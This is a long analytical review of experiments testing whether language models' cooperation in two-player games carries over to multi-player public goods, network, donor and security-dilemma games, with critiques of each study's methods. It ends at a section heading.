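Players end up with far more on average if everyone gives. If every donor gives away everything, then after round one half the players have nothing and the other half have 30 units, their original 10 plus 20 from the donor. In round two, each player with 30 units gives them away, and the recipient gets 60. After twelve rounds, half the players have 61,440 units and the rest have nothing, an average of 30,720. Because receiving in the last round is such an advantage, Vallinder and Hughes run each game twice, so that everyone gets a turn at it, and average the scores.

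The six players with the highest scores then survive. Six new copies of the model read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes its own version of those strategies. The new group of twelve plays again, and this continues for ten generations. The model never changes, so any trend comes from the written strategies.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each model. Average resources fell over the generations in all five GPT-4o runs. Several Gemini societies improved for a while and then collapsed. Claude's societies became much more cooperative in three runs but not in the other two. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent a generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. In the example strategies they print, Claude's opening donation also rises, from 40 per cent in the first generation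 to 62 per cent in the tenth, while GPT-4o's falls from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

Claude's two failures count against the idea of a fixed tendency to cooperate, since the model and the rules were the same in all five runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. The three successful societies donated 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average in the first generation, while the two that failed donated 44 and 47 per cent. This pattern fits their explanation, but five runs are too few to establish it.

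The models also differed in how they used punishment. In a second version of the game, a donor could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude punished in 0.06 per cent of encounters, and its societies did somewhat better than in the first version. Gemini punished in 14 per cent, and its societies ended up much poorer.

GPT-4o is the most useful model for comparing pairs with groups. In Pal and colleagues' two-player tests, it always opened by cooperating and always returned cooperation, but in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, groups of GPT-4o agents drifted towards giving almost nothing. The difference may come from the prompt rather than the number of players, because GPT-4o also defected in pairs when told to maximise its own points, and Vallinder and Hughes's prompt includes a similar instruction.

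Vallinder and Hughes's claim that no two players meet twice, which would rule out direct reciprocity, is also doubtful. If players alternate between donor and recipient, each can meet only the six players on the opposite schedule, so twelve rounds must include repeat meetings. These repeats probably matter little, because the prompt seldom includes anything about the donor's past dealings with the recipient.

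Vallinder and Hughes conclude that their experiments refute the claim that language models are universally capable of evolving cooperation as people do. They don't use their results to argue that cooperation carries over to groups.

### Group averages and individual play

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used far larger groups. They repeated an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, replacing each person with a language model. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and sixteen neighbours. Each player makes the same move against all of its neighbours in a round, so a player who defects to punish one neighbour also hurts the rest.

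A player earns 7 from each cooperating neighbour if it cooperates and 10 if it defects. It earns nothing from neighbours that defect. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because defecting never earns less than cooperating but earns the same when all of a player's neighbours defect.

The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and found that cooperation varied widely, with Qwen3 32B cooperating most. They chose a Llama 4 model for the main analysis because its average cooperation rate was closest to the human average. The table shows the share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets. In the "rewired" versions, neighbours changed every round.

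| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Lattice, rewired | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Uneven network | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Uneven network, rewired | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. The averages were also fairly close, though partly because of how the researchers chose the model.

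Individual copies of Llama 4 played much less like people. People differed widely in how often they cooperated, while the copies mostly stayed near their group's average. In the uneven network with fixed neighbours, a simulated population whose members all cooperated at random with the same probability matched the spread of human behaviour better than Llama 4 did. The models also responded differently to their neighbours than people did. On the lattice, after a player defected, the relationship between its neighbours' cooperation and its next move was the reverse of the one seen in people. Replacing a fifth of the models with players who moved at random brought some measures closer to the human data, but the decision rules still didn't match.

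The experiment shows that a large group of models can sustain some cooperation without talking. It gives little support to the idea that high two-player rates carry over, since Llama 4 cooperated in only about a quarter to a third of rounds. The researchers didn't run a two-player version with the same prompt and payoffs, so the size of any drop is unknown. Their main finding was that a group's average can look familiar even when the models play in an unfamiliar way. The average therefore can't show that a model has carried a particular habit, such as returning cooperation, from pairs into groups.

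### When the prompt supplies a group goal

Some of the more encouraging group results come from experiments in which researchers asked the models to care about the group. Tonini and Galke tested a theory about people on language models. According to the theory, repeated meetings and rivalry between groups produce more cooperation together than either does alone. Each experiment used six copies of a single model, which was Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning or Cogito 14B.

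Every match was still a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma, and either player could leave early. In one tournament, all six played each other as individuals. In another, they formed two teams of three and played only members of the opposing team. The combined tournament kept the teams, but everyone played everyone, including teammates. The table gives the share of rounds in which the models cooperated, with the rate for opening moves in brackets.

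| Model | Individuals | Rival team only | Teams, everyone plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.22 (0.27) | 0.23 (0.26) | 0.32 (0.39) |
| Phi-4 | 0.21 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.29) | 0.43 (0.43) |
| Cogito | 0.50 (0.61) | 0.59 (0.71) | 0.55 (0.65) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 fit the theory, but Cogito doesn't. Cogito did worst on questions about the rules and the state of play, so its higher cooperation may partly reflect a weaker grasp of the game.

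However, the prompt gave players a different goal in each tournament. Individuals had to get the highest personal score, and teams that played only their rivals had to get the highest group score. In the combined tournament, players had to aim for both. With the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates who cooperate add 6 points to their team's total, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so a player who wants the highest group score should cooperate with teammates. Teammates met in six of the fifteen matches, and most of the extra cooperation occurred in those six.

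The rise in cooperation on opening moves is more interesting, because the prompt hid the opponent's team in the first round. A player who knew the schedule could still work out that it had a 40 per cent chance of facing a teammate. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to team goals, but it is weak evidence that they tend to cooperate in general.

Li and colleagues placed 225 copies of a model in a simulated town with nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50. A resident's satisfaction depends on ρ, the fraction of places filled in their neighbourhood. It equals 2ρ when the neighbourhood is less than half full and 1.5 − ρ when it is more than half full, so it is highest at exactly half. Because satisfaction falls more slowly above half than below it, residents have a reason to leave emptier neighbourhoods for fuller ones.

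A resident might move from a neighbourhood of 30 people to one of 20 and lower its own satisfaction from 0.90 to 0.84. The 29 people it leaves behind each gain 0.02 and the 20 it joins each gain 0.04, a total of 1.38. Li and colleagues count a move like this as altruistic, along with moves that help the group without making the mover worse off. They count moves that harm the group without making the mover worse off as egoistic.

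| Model | Welfare as a share of the maximum | Altruistic moves | Egoistic moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 0.86 | 0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.00 | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 51.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 53.8% | 0% |

With a public message board, o1-mini's welfare score rose to 0.93, but o3-mini's barely changed. Li and colleagues conclude that some models are egoists that adapt to social norms and others are altruists by nature. They found this difference with all three versions of the prompt they tried, which is some evidence that it comes from the models and not from the prompt's wording.

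However, the prompt told every resident to consider both its own satisfaction and everyone's combined satisfaction. A model that moved for the common good may have been following the instruction about combined satisfaction more closely than the one about its own. The town is also partly a coordination problem, because the ideal outcome, with 25 people in every neighbourhood, gives each resident the highest possible satisfaction, and nobody has a reason to leave once the group gets there. The percentages may also be based on very few moves. Gemini's figures, for example, are exactly what 13 moves would produce if seven were altruistic.

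### From games to scientific work

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* contains the most direct test of whether behaviour in games predicts anything outside them. The researchers measured how 41 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, each played six games. They then had teams made up of copies of the same model write scientific reports.

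Each game has ten players in two groups of five. In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. In the common-pool resource game, each player can take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and the remaining tokens are tripled and shared equally. If all ten take nothing, each gets 30 tokens, and if all take 10, each gets 10. A variant lets players pay to fine members of their own group. There is also a collective-risk dilemma, a public goods game with one pot for the group and another for everybody, and a team production game described below.

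For the scientific work, four teams of two or three agents handle data, modelling, evaluation and writing, in that order. The teams share a budget of between $0.50 and $10. The tasks, such as finding patterns in animal populations or faults in sensor readings, use artificial data, so the researchers know the right answers. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers ran 17,388 simulations across 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

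They then used a regression to estimate how each game measure relates to the grades. It controls for scores on three benchmarks (instruction following, knowledge and mathematics), model size, and whether the model is a reasoning variant. It also controls for the task, the budget, how much of the budget agents could see, team size and one change to the prompt. The table shows how much a grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a model is one standard deviation higher on a game measure.

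| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Team production: withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: extraction | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (uncertain sign) |
| Common pool with fines: extraction | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: contribution to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

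Some evidence supports this position. Almost every game measure is related to the report grades after the controls, and some are more strongly related to accuracy than the benchmarks are. Models that put in more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, and so did models that took less from the common pool. Most of the results also held when the researchers estimated game behaviour without using the report grades.

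The games predict the grades, but more cooperative play did not consistently go with better reports. Four of the six games have a clear cooperative direction: more effort, less extraction (with or without fines) and larger contributions. Of the twelve estimates from those games, four link more cooperative play to better reports, seven link it to worse ones, and one is too uncertain to show a direction. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and much less complete reports.

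The two common-pool results for quality are hard to believe. An increase of 0.651 is about two thirds of the scale, and the estimate for the same game with fines is almost as large in the opposite direction. This is probably because the two measures overlap so much that the regression can't separate them well. Added together, the estimates imply that a model that extracts one standard deviation more in both versions would score 0.131 higher on quality and 0.045 lower on accuracy.

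Team production is the only game whose measure points the same way for all three grades, and the researchers treat it as the most consistent predictor. Each player can withdraw up to 10 units from a shared pool of 200, at a cost to itself of 1 point per unit, to improve its own work. The program multiplies together the quality of everyone's work in a group, so one member who withdraws nothing reduces the group's output to zero. If both groups produce at least 50, every player gets 20 points. When all ten withdraw 6 units, 140 of the 200 remain and each group produces

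1000 × (140 / 200) × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54,

which is just enough. When all withdraw 5, each group produces about 23 and everyone loses what they spent.

A free-rider in this game withdraws nothing, and a player who withdraws more than 6 is wasteful, not selfish. How to interpret the finding that models with higher withdrawals wrote worse reports therefore depends on how much most models withdrew. If most withdrew more than 6, the teams that wrote better reports avoided waste, but if most withdrew less, those teams invested too little in the game.

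The six measures also do not add up to one cooperative disposition. Several small models put in nearly maximum effort in the weakest-link game, gave far more than necessary in the collective-risk game, and took nearly everything they could from the common pool. Choosing a high number every time would produce all three results, though it looks generous in the first two games and greedy in the third. Across the models, 64 per cent of play was close to the best group outcome in the weakest-link game, where nobody gains by doing less than the others. In the two games that reward free-riding, the figure was 2.4 per cent (public goods) and 0.5 per cent (common pool). The researchers conclude that the models have no uniform bias towards helping the group.

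The estimates are also less certain than you would expect from thousands of runs. Each model has only one score per game, so there are only 41 cases for comparing game behaviour, and the regression uses eleven model characteristics to explain them. The regression has no separate term for other differences in how well models do the work, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. Some models also contributed much more data than others. One small Granite model appears in 179 conditions, while Gemma 4 31B appears in six.

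One of the few experiments on this question asked models in the prompt to think about what the other players believe and want. This moved their play slightly closer to the best group outcome. The same kind of prompt made the scientific reports somewhat more complete, but didn't improve their accuracy or quality. Making models more cooperative in games therefore did little to improve most of the work that the games are meant to predict.

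The study also can't show whether two-player results carry over to groups, because none of its games has two players. The researchers varied group size from three to ten in most games and found no clear effect on cooperation. This is evidence against the idea that every extra player reduces cooperation, but it doesn't show whether cooperation changes when a game goes from two players to several.

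Finally, the scientific teams don't face a social dilemma. Every agent works on the same report, and none has a payoff of its own that it could increase by letting others do the work. A social dilemma tests whether agents will give something up for others, and agents with a shared goal can coordinate on a large scale without being willing to do that.

### Cooperation with similar partners

Almost all the evidence that cooperation carries over to groups comes from groups of copies. This matters if models cooperate because they believe the other players think as they do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by telling models, before a single-round prisoner's dilemma, how similar they were to their partner on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

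When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o often seemed to choose at random. When the prompt included a similarity score, six of the eight always defected at a score of 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the score rose to 80 per cent, where it cooperated 70 per cent of the time, but went back to defecting at higher scores.

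When explaining their choices, the models mostly wrote about maximising their own points and seldom mentioned everyone's welfare. Many treated the score as the probability b that the partner would make the same choice. In a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a model might assume that the partner will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns an average of 2b points and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one half. If the model instead assumes that the partner will otherwise make the opposite choice, defecting earns an average of b + 3(1 − b), and cooperating is better only if b is above three quarters. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions, the first more often.

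The same reasoning can be applied to a public goods game with n players and a multiplier of 1.5. If each of the others matches a contributor with probability b and otherwise keeps its money, contributing is worthwhile when

(1.5 / n) × (1 + (n − 1)b) ≥ 1.

With three players, b must be at least 0.5, the same as in the pair, and with ten it must be at least 0.63. The calculation therefore allows cooperation in groups for many values of b, but Kundu and colleagues found that similarity was much less effective with more than two players.

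If a model cooperates with a copy because it expects the copy to choose as it does, self-play will overstate how much it cooperates in a mixed group. This would be a serious problem for the group results above, but only if the model knows or guesses that its partners are similar. Most experiments don't tell the model this, and the same models defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. In a repeated game, a copy could still infer similarity from a long record of matching moves. Kundu and colleagues point to later work in which agents do infer it from the history of play.

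The gap in cooperation between groups of copies and mixed groups could also be smaller than the argument implies. When Kundu and colleagues asked models to compare themselves with other models by reading their reasoning, they consistently rated the others as very similar. Gemini and Claude also responded to random similarity scores. In Pal and colleagues' open-ended two-player games, different models cooperated with each other as fully as copies did.

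Those were pairs, though, and their prompt gave them no goal. The donor-game societies, the network players, the tournament teams, the simulated towns and the scientific teams each used a single model, or one model plus players who moved at random. Vallinder and Hughes expect mixed populations to be far more common in practice.

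## The case that adding players breaks cooperation

The argument that adding players breaks cooperation starts with incentives, and it would apply even to a model that is consistently inclined to cooperate. In a public goods game, a player can't retaliate against only the defector, as it can in a two-player game.

Suppose ten players have a marginal per-capita return of 0.5 and one of them free-rides. If another player retaliates by keeping its own point, the free-rider loses half a point, but so does each of the eight players who contributed. The retaliator ends up half a point better off than if it had contributed. It looks like one more free-rider to the rest of the group, who may retaliate against it too.

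### Deterring a free-rider

A group can still use grim trigger. Suppose N players each have 1 point a round, and everyone contributes until somebody withholds, after which nobody contributes again. Call the marginal per-capita return m. While all contribute, each player receives mN a round. A player who withholds gets 1 + m(N − 1) in that round, which is its own point plus its share of the others' contributions, and 1 point in every later round. With continuation probability δ, contributing is at least as good when

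mN / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 + m(N − 1) + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(N − 1)).

The numerator is what a player saves by withholding its contribution for one round. The denominator is the income from other players' contributions that the player risks losing in each later round.

Whether this threshold rises or falls as the group grows depends on what the experimenter keeps constant.

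| Players | Threshold with m fixed at 0.5 | Threshold with the multiplier fixed at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 0.33 (m = 0.75) |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 (m = 0.50) |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.58 (m = 0.30) |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.63 (m = 0.15) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.66 (m = 0.015) |

The first entry is blank because a pair with m = 0.5 has a multiplier of 1, so contributing produces nothing. With m fixed, cooperation becomes easier to sustain in larger groups because each extra contributor adds to what a free-rider stands to lose. With the multiplier fixed at 1.5, each player's return shrinks as the group grows and the threshold rises, although it never passes 1/1.5, or 0.67. Adding seven players to the same three-player game can therefore lead to opposite predictions, so a comparison of group sizes is hard to interpret unless it reports what stayed constant. Tewolde and colleagues' two-player prisoner's dilemma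 and three-player public goods game have the same threshold, 0.5, which makes them better matched than most.

The formula also assumes that every other player retaliates. If only q of them stop contributing, the threshold becomes (1 − m) / (qm). With a continuation probability of 0.8, deterring a free-rider takes two retaliators when m = 0.5, but eight of the other nine players in the ten-player game with a multiplier of 1.5. Models that forgive quickly can restore cooperation in a pair after a mistake, but in a large group with a low return, a few such models are enough to make free-riding profitable.

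### Mistakes

Under grim trigger, a single mistake by anyone ends cooperation for good, and larger groups have more chances to make one. Suppose each player accidentally fails to cooperate in 5 per cent of rounds. The probability that N players get through a round without a mistake is 0.95 to the power N, which is 0.90 for two players, 0.86 for three and 0.60 for ten. On average, the first mistake comes in about the tenth round for a pair, the seventh for a group of three, and the second or third for a group of ten.

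Groups can protect themselves by tolerating a few defections. If ten players keep contributing unless at least two withhold, the chance that a round passes without setting off retaliation is 0.91, about the same as for a pair under grim trigger. But one of the ten can then withhold on purpose and appear to have made a mistake. Forgiving errors also invites exploitation in a pair, but there each player knows who defected. In many group games, players see only how many others contributed.

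### Group size in experiments with people

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) reports experiments with people that varied both the number of players and the marginal return. Larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew, but Isaac and Walker found no support for an effect of numbers alone.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of 4 to 100 people. They reported that larger groups were not necessarily worse at providing a public good, contrary to a widely held view. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 did better than groups of 4 and 10 when the marginal return was 0.3, but group size had no significant effect when the return was 0.75. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation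 in Small Groups*, compared groups of four and eight and also found that the larger groups cooperated more when the return was low.

These results are in the direction the formula gives for a fixed m, but people could have produced them without reasoning about retaliation. With a return of 0.3, a contributed point creates 1.2 points in total for a group of four and 30 for a group of 100, so a person who cares about the group has far more reason to give in the larger one. The smallest groups in the 1994 experiments had four players, so the experiments don't show what happens when a pair gains a third member.

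### A third player in a security dilemma

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) made exactly that change. Its game is a security dilemma, a situation from international relations in which each side may strike first because it fears that the other will. In every period, each player chooses to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes without assigning points, in the same order as a prisoner's dilemma. From best to worst, they are attacking a player who does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while under attack.

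In the basic version, two players don't know how many periods there will be, though the program stops after ten. Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time, by adding a third player, telling two players that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting two players post public messages. Four models each played every version 20 times, for 80 games per version. Chupilkin calls any game with an attack a war. The table shows the number of wars for each model, with some counts calculated from the averages he reports with one model left out.

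| Model | Two players | Three players | Two players, known end | Two players, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemini | 18 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 19 | 20 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| *Share of all 80 games* | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Every model fought more often with three players. Some of that increase would have happened even if nobody had played differently, because one attacker is enough to start a war and a third player adds another possible attacker.

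If all players attacked independently and at the same rate, peace in 35 per cent of two-player games would mean that each player held back with probability √0.35, or 0.59. Three players would then all hold back with probability 0.59³, or 0.21, and the war rate would be 79 per cent. This is close to the observed 81.3 per cent, so adding a third player seems to have barely changed how the models behaved.

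However, the same assumption implies that both players should have attacked in about 13 of the 80 two-player games, but they did so in 27. The mismatch arises because the calculation pools three models that usually fight and one that never did. Repeating it for each model separately gives about 26 games in which both attack, close to the actual 27, and predicts wars in only 71 per cent of three-player games. So of the 16-point rise, roughly 6 points come from having an extra player who might attack, and 10 come from models playing differently.

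Sonnet accounts for most of those 10 points. It had six wars, and the calculation predicts none. If the third player made no real difference to Sonnet, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The other three models had 59 wars in 60 games. The prediction was about 57, so they could not have exceeded it by much. Counting attackers instead of wars avoids this ceiling. In the final period, 79 of 160 players (49 per cent) attacked in two-player games, compared with 149 of 240 (62 per cent) in three-player games. A few of the three-player attacks came late in long games, but the figure is at least 55 per cent even without any of the late wars. The third player seems to have made individual players more aggressive.

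The experiment is much less informative about why cooperation in a group might break down over time. An attack ends the game, so no player can retaliate or forgive, and deterrence in a repeated game depends on both. The experiment mostly measures the opening move, since 51 of the 52 two-player wars and 59 of the 65 three-player wars began in the first period.

Three of the four models in Chupilkin's experiment also mostly failed to cooperate in the two-player game, so there was little cooperation for a third player to break. At least one GPT-5 player attacked in 19 of 20 two-player games, although GPT-5 opened with cooperation all 50 times in Pal and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. In an ordinary repeated game, a player who opens with cooperation loses at most one round before it can respond. In Chupilkin's game, the loss is final, and the prompt describes it as the worst outcome.

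Knowing when the game would end had a larger effect than adding a third player. All 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period and the other 20 after an average of 6.8 peaceful periods. These totals are consistent with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini attacking at once and Sonnet holding out until about the eighth period. GPT-5 and Gemini wrote out the backward-induction argument in their reasoning before attacking. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, by contrast, most models cooperated to the end, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round.

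Wars fell from 52 to 34 when players could send messages, but almost all of the drop came before any player had read one. Players could read a message only in the period after it was posted, and first-period wars fell from 51 to 33. The difference by then was that the prompt offered a public channel. Expecting to talk may have made the models more trusting, or the mention of messages may have made the game seem friendlier. The messages could only help to keep a peace that already existed. In some games, GPT-5 used them to propose a rule that either side should announce an attack one period ahead.

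Chupilkin also classified the explanations that the models wrote before each move. With a third player, the share of explanations about striking first for safety rose from 27.9 to 34.4 per cent, while the share about cooperating because the game might continue fell from 50.8 to 41.1 per cent. He takes this as a sign that extra players make models feel more exposed. But he counted every explanation separately, and a peaceful two-player game produces 20 of them while one that ends immediately produces two. Peaceful games supply about 84 per cent of the explanations with two players and 61 per cent with three. This drop alone would shift the shares in the direction he found, even if the third player did not change how the models reasoned.

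### Selection in groups of 4 and 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups. As in the earlier two-player simulations, models write complete strategies in plain language, which a program runs as code. Groups of hundreds are practical because the simulation doesn't query a model in every round. The latest version uses Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The prompt asks for either a collective strategy or a selfish one, using synonyms such as "prosocial" or "opportunistic". Players are anonymous, so a strategy can respond to how many others cooperated but not to any particular player.

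The strategies play three games. In the public goods game, the multiplier is 2. In the collective-risk dilemma, each contribution costs 1 point, and every player receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool resource game, a player can harvest at a restrained rate or at twice that rate. The stock fully recovers each round if everyone harvests at the restrained rate, but disappears in one round if everyone harvests at the higher rate.

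Willis and colleagues then simulate selection by payoff. Each simulated user chooses a model and an instruction, and users whose agents earn less tend to copy those whose agents earn more. The table shows how many users end up with collective strategies, along with welfare on a scale from 0 (the worst total the group could get) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
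|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 10% | 63% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 19% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 54% | 20% | 90% | 14% |

These figures come from runs in which every agent played 16 games before users reconsidered their choice. Results were similar with four games, so the better outcomes in small groups don't depend on a few cooperative agents happening to meet one another every time. Stronger selection generally left fewer collective strategies at both group sizes.

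The public goods result is the least surprising. With the multiplier fixed at 2, a player who contributes a point gets back 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss per point nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. The experiment changed the number of players and the incentive together, the confound that Isaac and Walker identified in 1988.

The other two games are a better test, because the payoffs for each player don't shrink as the group grows. Group size instead changes how much difference one player can make. In the common-pool game, one player harvesting greedily from a full stock lowers the next round's stock by about 16 per cent in a group of four, so that player soon feels some of the damage. In a group of 64, the drop is less than 1 per cent. In the collective-risk game, a player's contribution matters only if the group would otherwise fall just short,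 and without communication a large group has no easy way to agree on which half should contribute.

Groups of 64 have a collective-risk score of 23 per cent even though Willis and colleagues report that mostly selfish populations of that size never reach the target. A group in which nobody contributes still scores about 24 per cent on these payoffs, because its members keep the points they would have wasted on a missed target.

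The code helps explain why selfish strategies do so well. Willis and colleagues print a typical public goods strategy for each model and instruction. All three collective strategies contribute in the first round and keep contributing as long as about half of the players do. A few mistakes in a group of 64 therefore won't set off retaliation, but nearly half of the group can also free-ride without consequences. A free-rider always earns exactly 1 point a round more than a contributor in the same group. In a group of four, the second or third free-rider is enough to bring contributions down. In a group of 64, a user who switches to a selfish agent will almost never be the one who causes that drop.

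Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to open with cooperation, and Willis and colleagues think this is a key reason why groups of only Gemini agents coped best with selfish instructions. The players knew in advance which round would be the last, and nearly all selfish strategies defected in it.

An earlier version of the study tested six models, most of them different from those in the latest version, and reported that Claude's exploitative strategies took over in almost every run with groups of 64. In the latest version, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies are the most common at that size in the public goods and collective-risk games, while Claude's are slightly ahead in the common-pool game. Which company's agents win evidently depends on which other models are competing. The effect of group size is the more reliable finding, since welfare was lower in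 groups of 64 than in groups of four in all three games in both versions.

These results differ greatly from those of the two-player simulations, where aggressive strategies rarely took over from an equal start unless moves sometimes went wrong. The number of players may not be the only cause, because the two sets of simulations also used different models, instructions and selection rules. Here too, the models produced selfish strategies only because they were prompted to. Willis and colleagues treat their results as indications of risk, not precise predictions. The strategies can't be revised during a game, the agents can't talk, and real users may stay with a familiar product even if another one earns more.

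### Public goods games for three and four

In the public goods game that Huynh and colleagues added to FAIRGAME in 2025, models choose each move themselves. Three copies of the same model (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o) play ten rounds, with prompts in English or Vietnamese. The game uses multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, for which the grim-trigger threshold would be 0.86, 0.25 and 0.02 if the game had no fixed end.

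The models cooperated more at higher multipliers. Across the conditions, they contributed in roughly 40 to 60 per cent of cases in the early rounds, but very rarely by the end. The decline was steeper in Vietnamese than in English. In the last rounds, the three players mostly made the same move, so they had generally all stopped contributing, rather than one free-riding on the other two.

About half of the opening moves in this game were defections, whereas nearly every model opens with cooperation in pairs. That difference fits the argument's prediction, but group size may not be the cause. The players knew when the game would end, and Huynh and colleagues didn't run a two-player version with the same payoffs. They also told some players to be selfish, and those players contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time, so any average that includes them understates how much an uninstructed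 model would give. The samples are also small. They planned ten runs per condition, but the averages use ten for Mistral, eight for Claude and six for GPT-4o.

Contributions don't always decline in groups of this size. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with a marginal return of 0.4. The game copied an experiment in which people's contributions declined, as they usually do. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size tested, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models contributed more when told that the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it.

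Teo doesn't regard this as successful cooperation. He argues that the models recognise the general type of game, settle on a way of playing it and then don't revise their view of the other players. A group of such models could contribute steadily for ten rounds and still have no defence against a free-rider, because its members wouldn't react to one. These models are also fairly old, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* reports that reasoning models often free-ride in public goods games.

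### Group sizes above three

The evidence doesn't show cooperation declining steadily between three players and ten, as it should if each additional player made cooperation harder. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* found no clear effect of group size over that range in most of its games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures how often nine models break a public promise about their next move, in three games with between three and ten players. The rate of broken promises showed no systematic trend with group size. In the game with the largest change, it fell by 8.6 percentage points between three players and ten, when it should have risen if adding players made cooperation harder.

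Neither study includes pairs, so cooperation could still change sharply between two players and three. It could also decline in groups much larger than ten. Some other experiments vary group size but don't directly address whether adding players reduces cooperation. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses groups of three to eight players and marginal returns from 0.4 to 0.8, but it varies them to check whether the effects of its other treatments persist.

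*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of group sizes, but in a game where nobody gains by defecting. Two agents drawn at random from a population each choose one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its recent encounters, and over many rounds the population usually settles on one word. To simulate populations of thousands, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew moves from those probabilities.

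Adding players prevented agreement in only a few cases, such as when large Llama populations chose between "old" and "young". It also made the outcome more predictable. In a small population, a few chance matches early on can decide which word wins. As the population grows, the same word wins more and more often, until it wins whenever the population agrees. Llama reached that point with only two agents for one pair of words, while Qwen needed about 10,000 for another pair. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which models followed a given majority less strongly as the group grew.

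A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" favoured "straight". Populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay", and smaller ones did not. This is evidence against a general rule that larger groups of models coordinate less well, but also against extrapolating from pairs to larger groups.

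## The case that two-player scores measure no stable trait

People who argue that cooperation carries over to groups and people who argue that extra players break it both assume that a two-player cooperation rate describes something lasting about the model. A model might cooperate because it weighs the payoffs and its partner's past moves, or because the prompt resembles texts in which people share equally. Either can produce a rate of 100 per cent in a single test, but only the first gives a reason to expect sensible play once the payoffs or the partners change.

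Researchers can test for this by changing something that should affect play, such as the stakes, or something that shouldn't, such as the layout of the prompt. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh and colleagues varied the stakes and the partners over 3,950 games of the collective-risk dilemma. The study tests whether a good record in self-play shows that a model responds to incentives, but it doesn't test two-player scores directly, because the game has six players and no two-player version.

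### When contributing cannot pay

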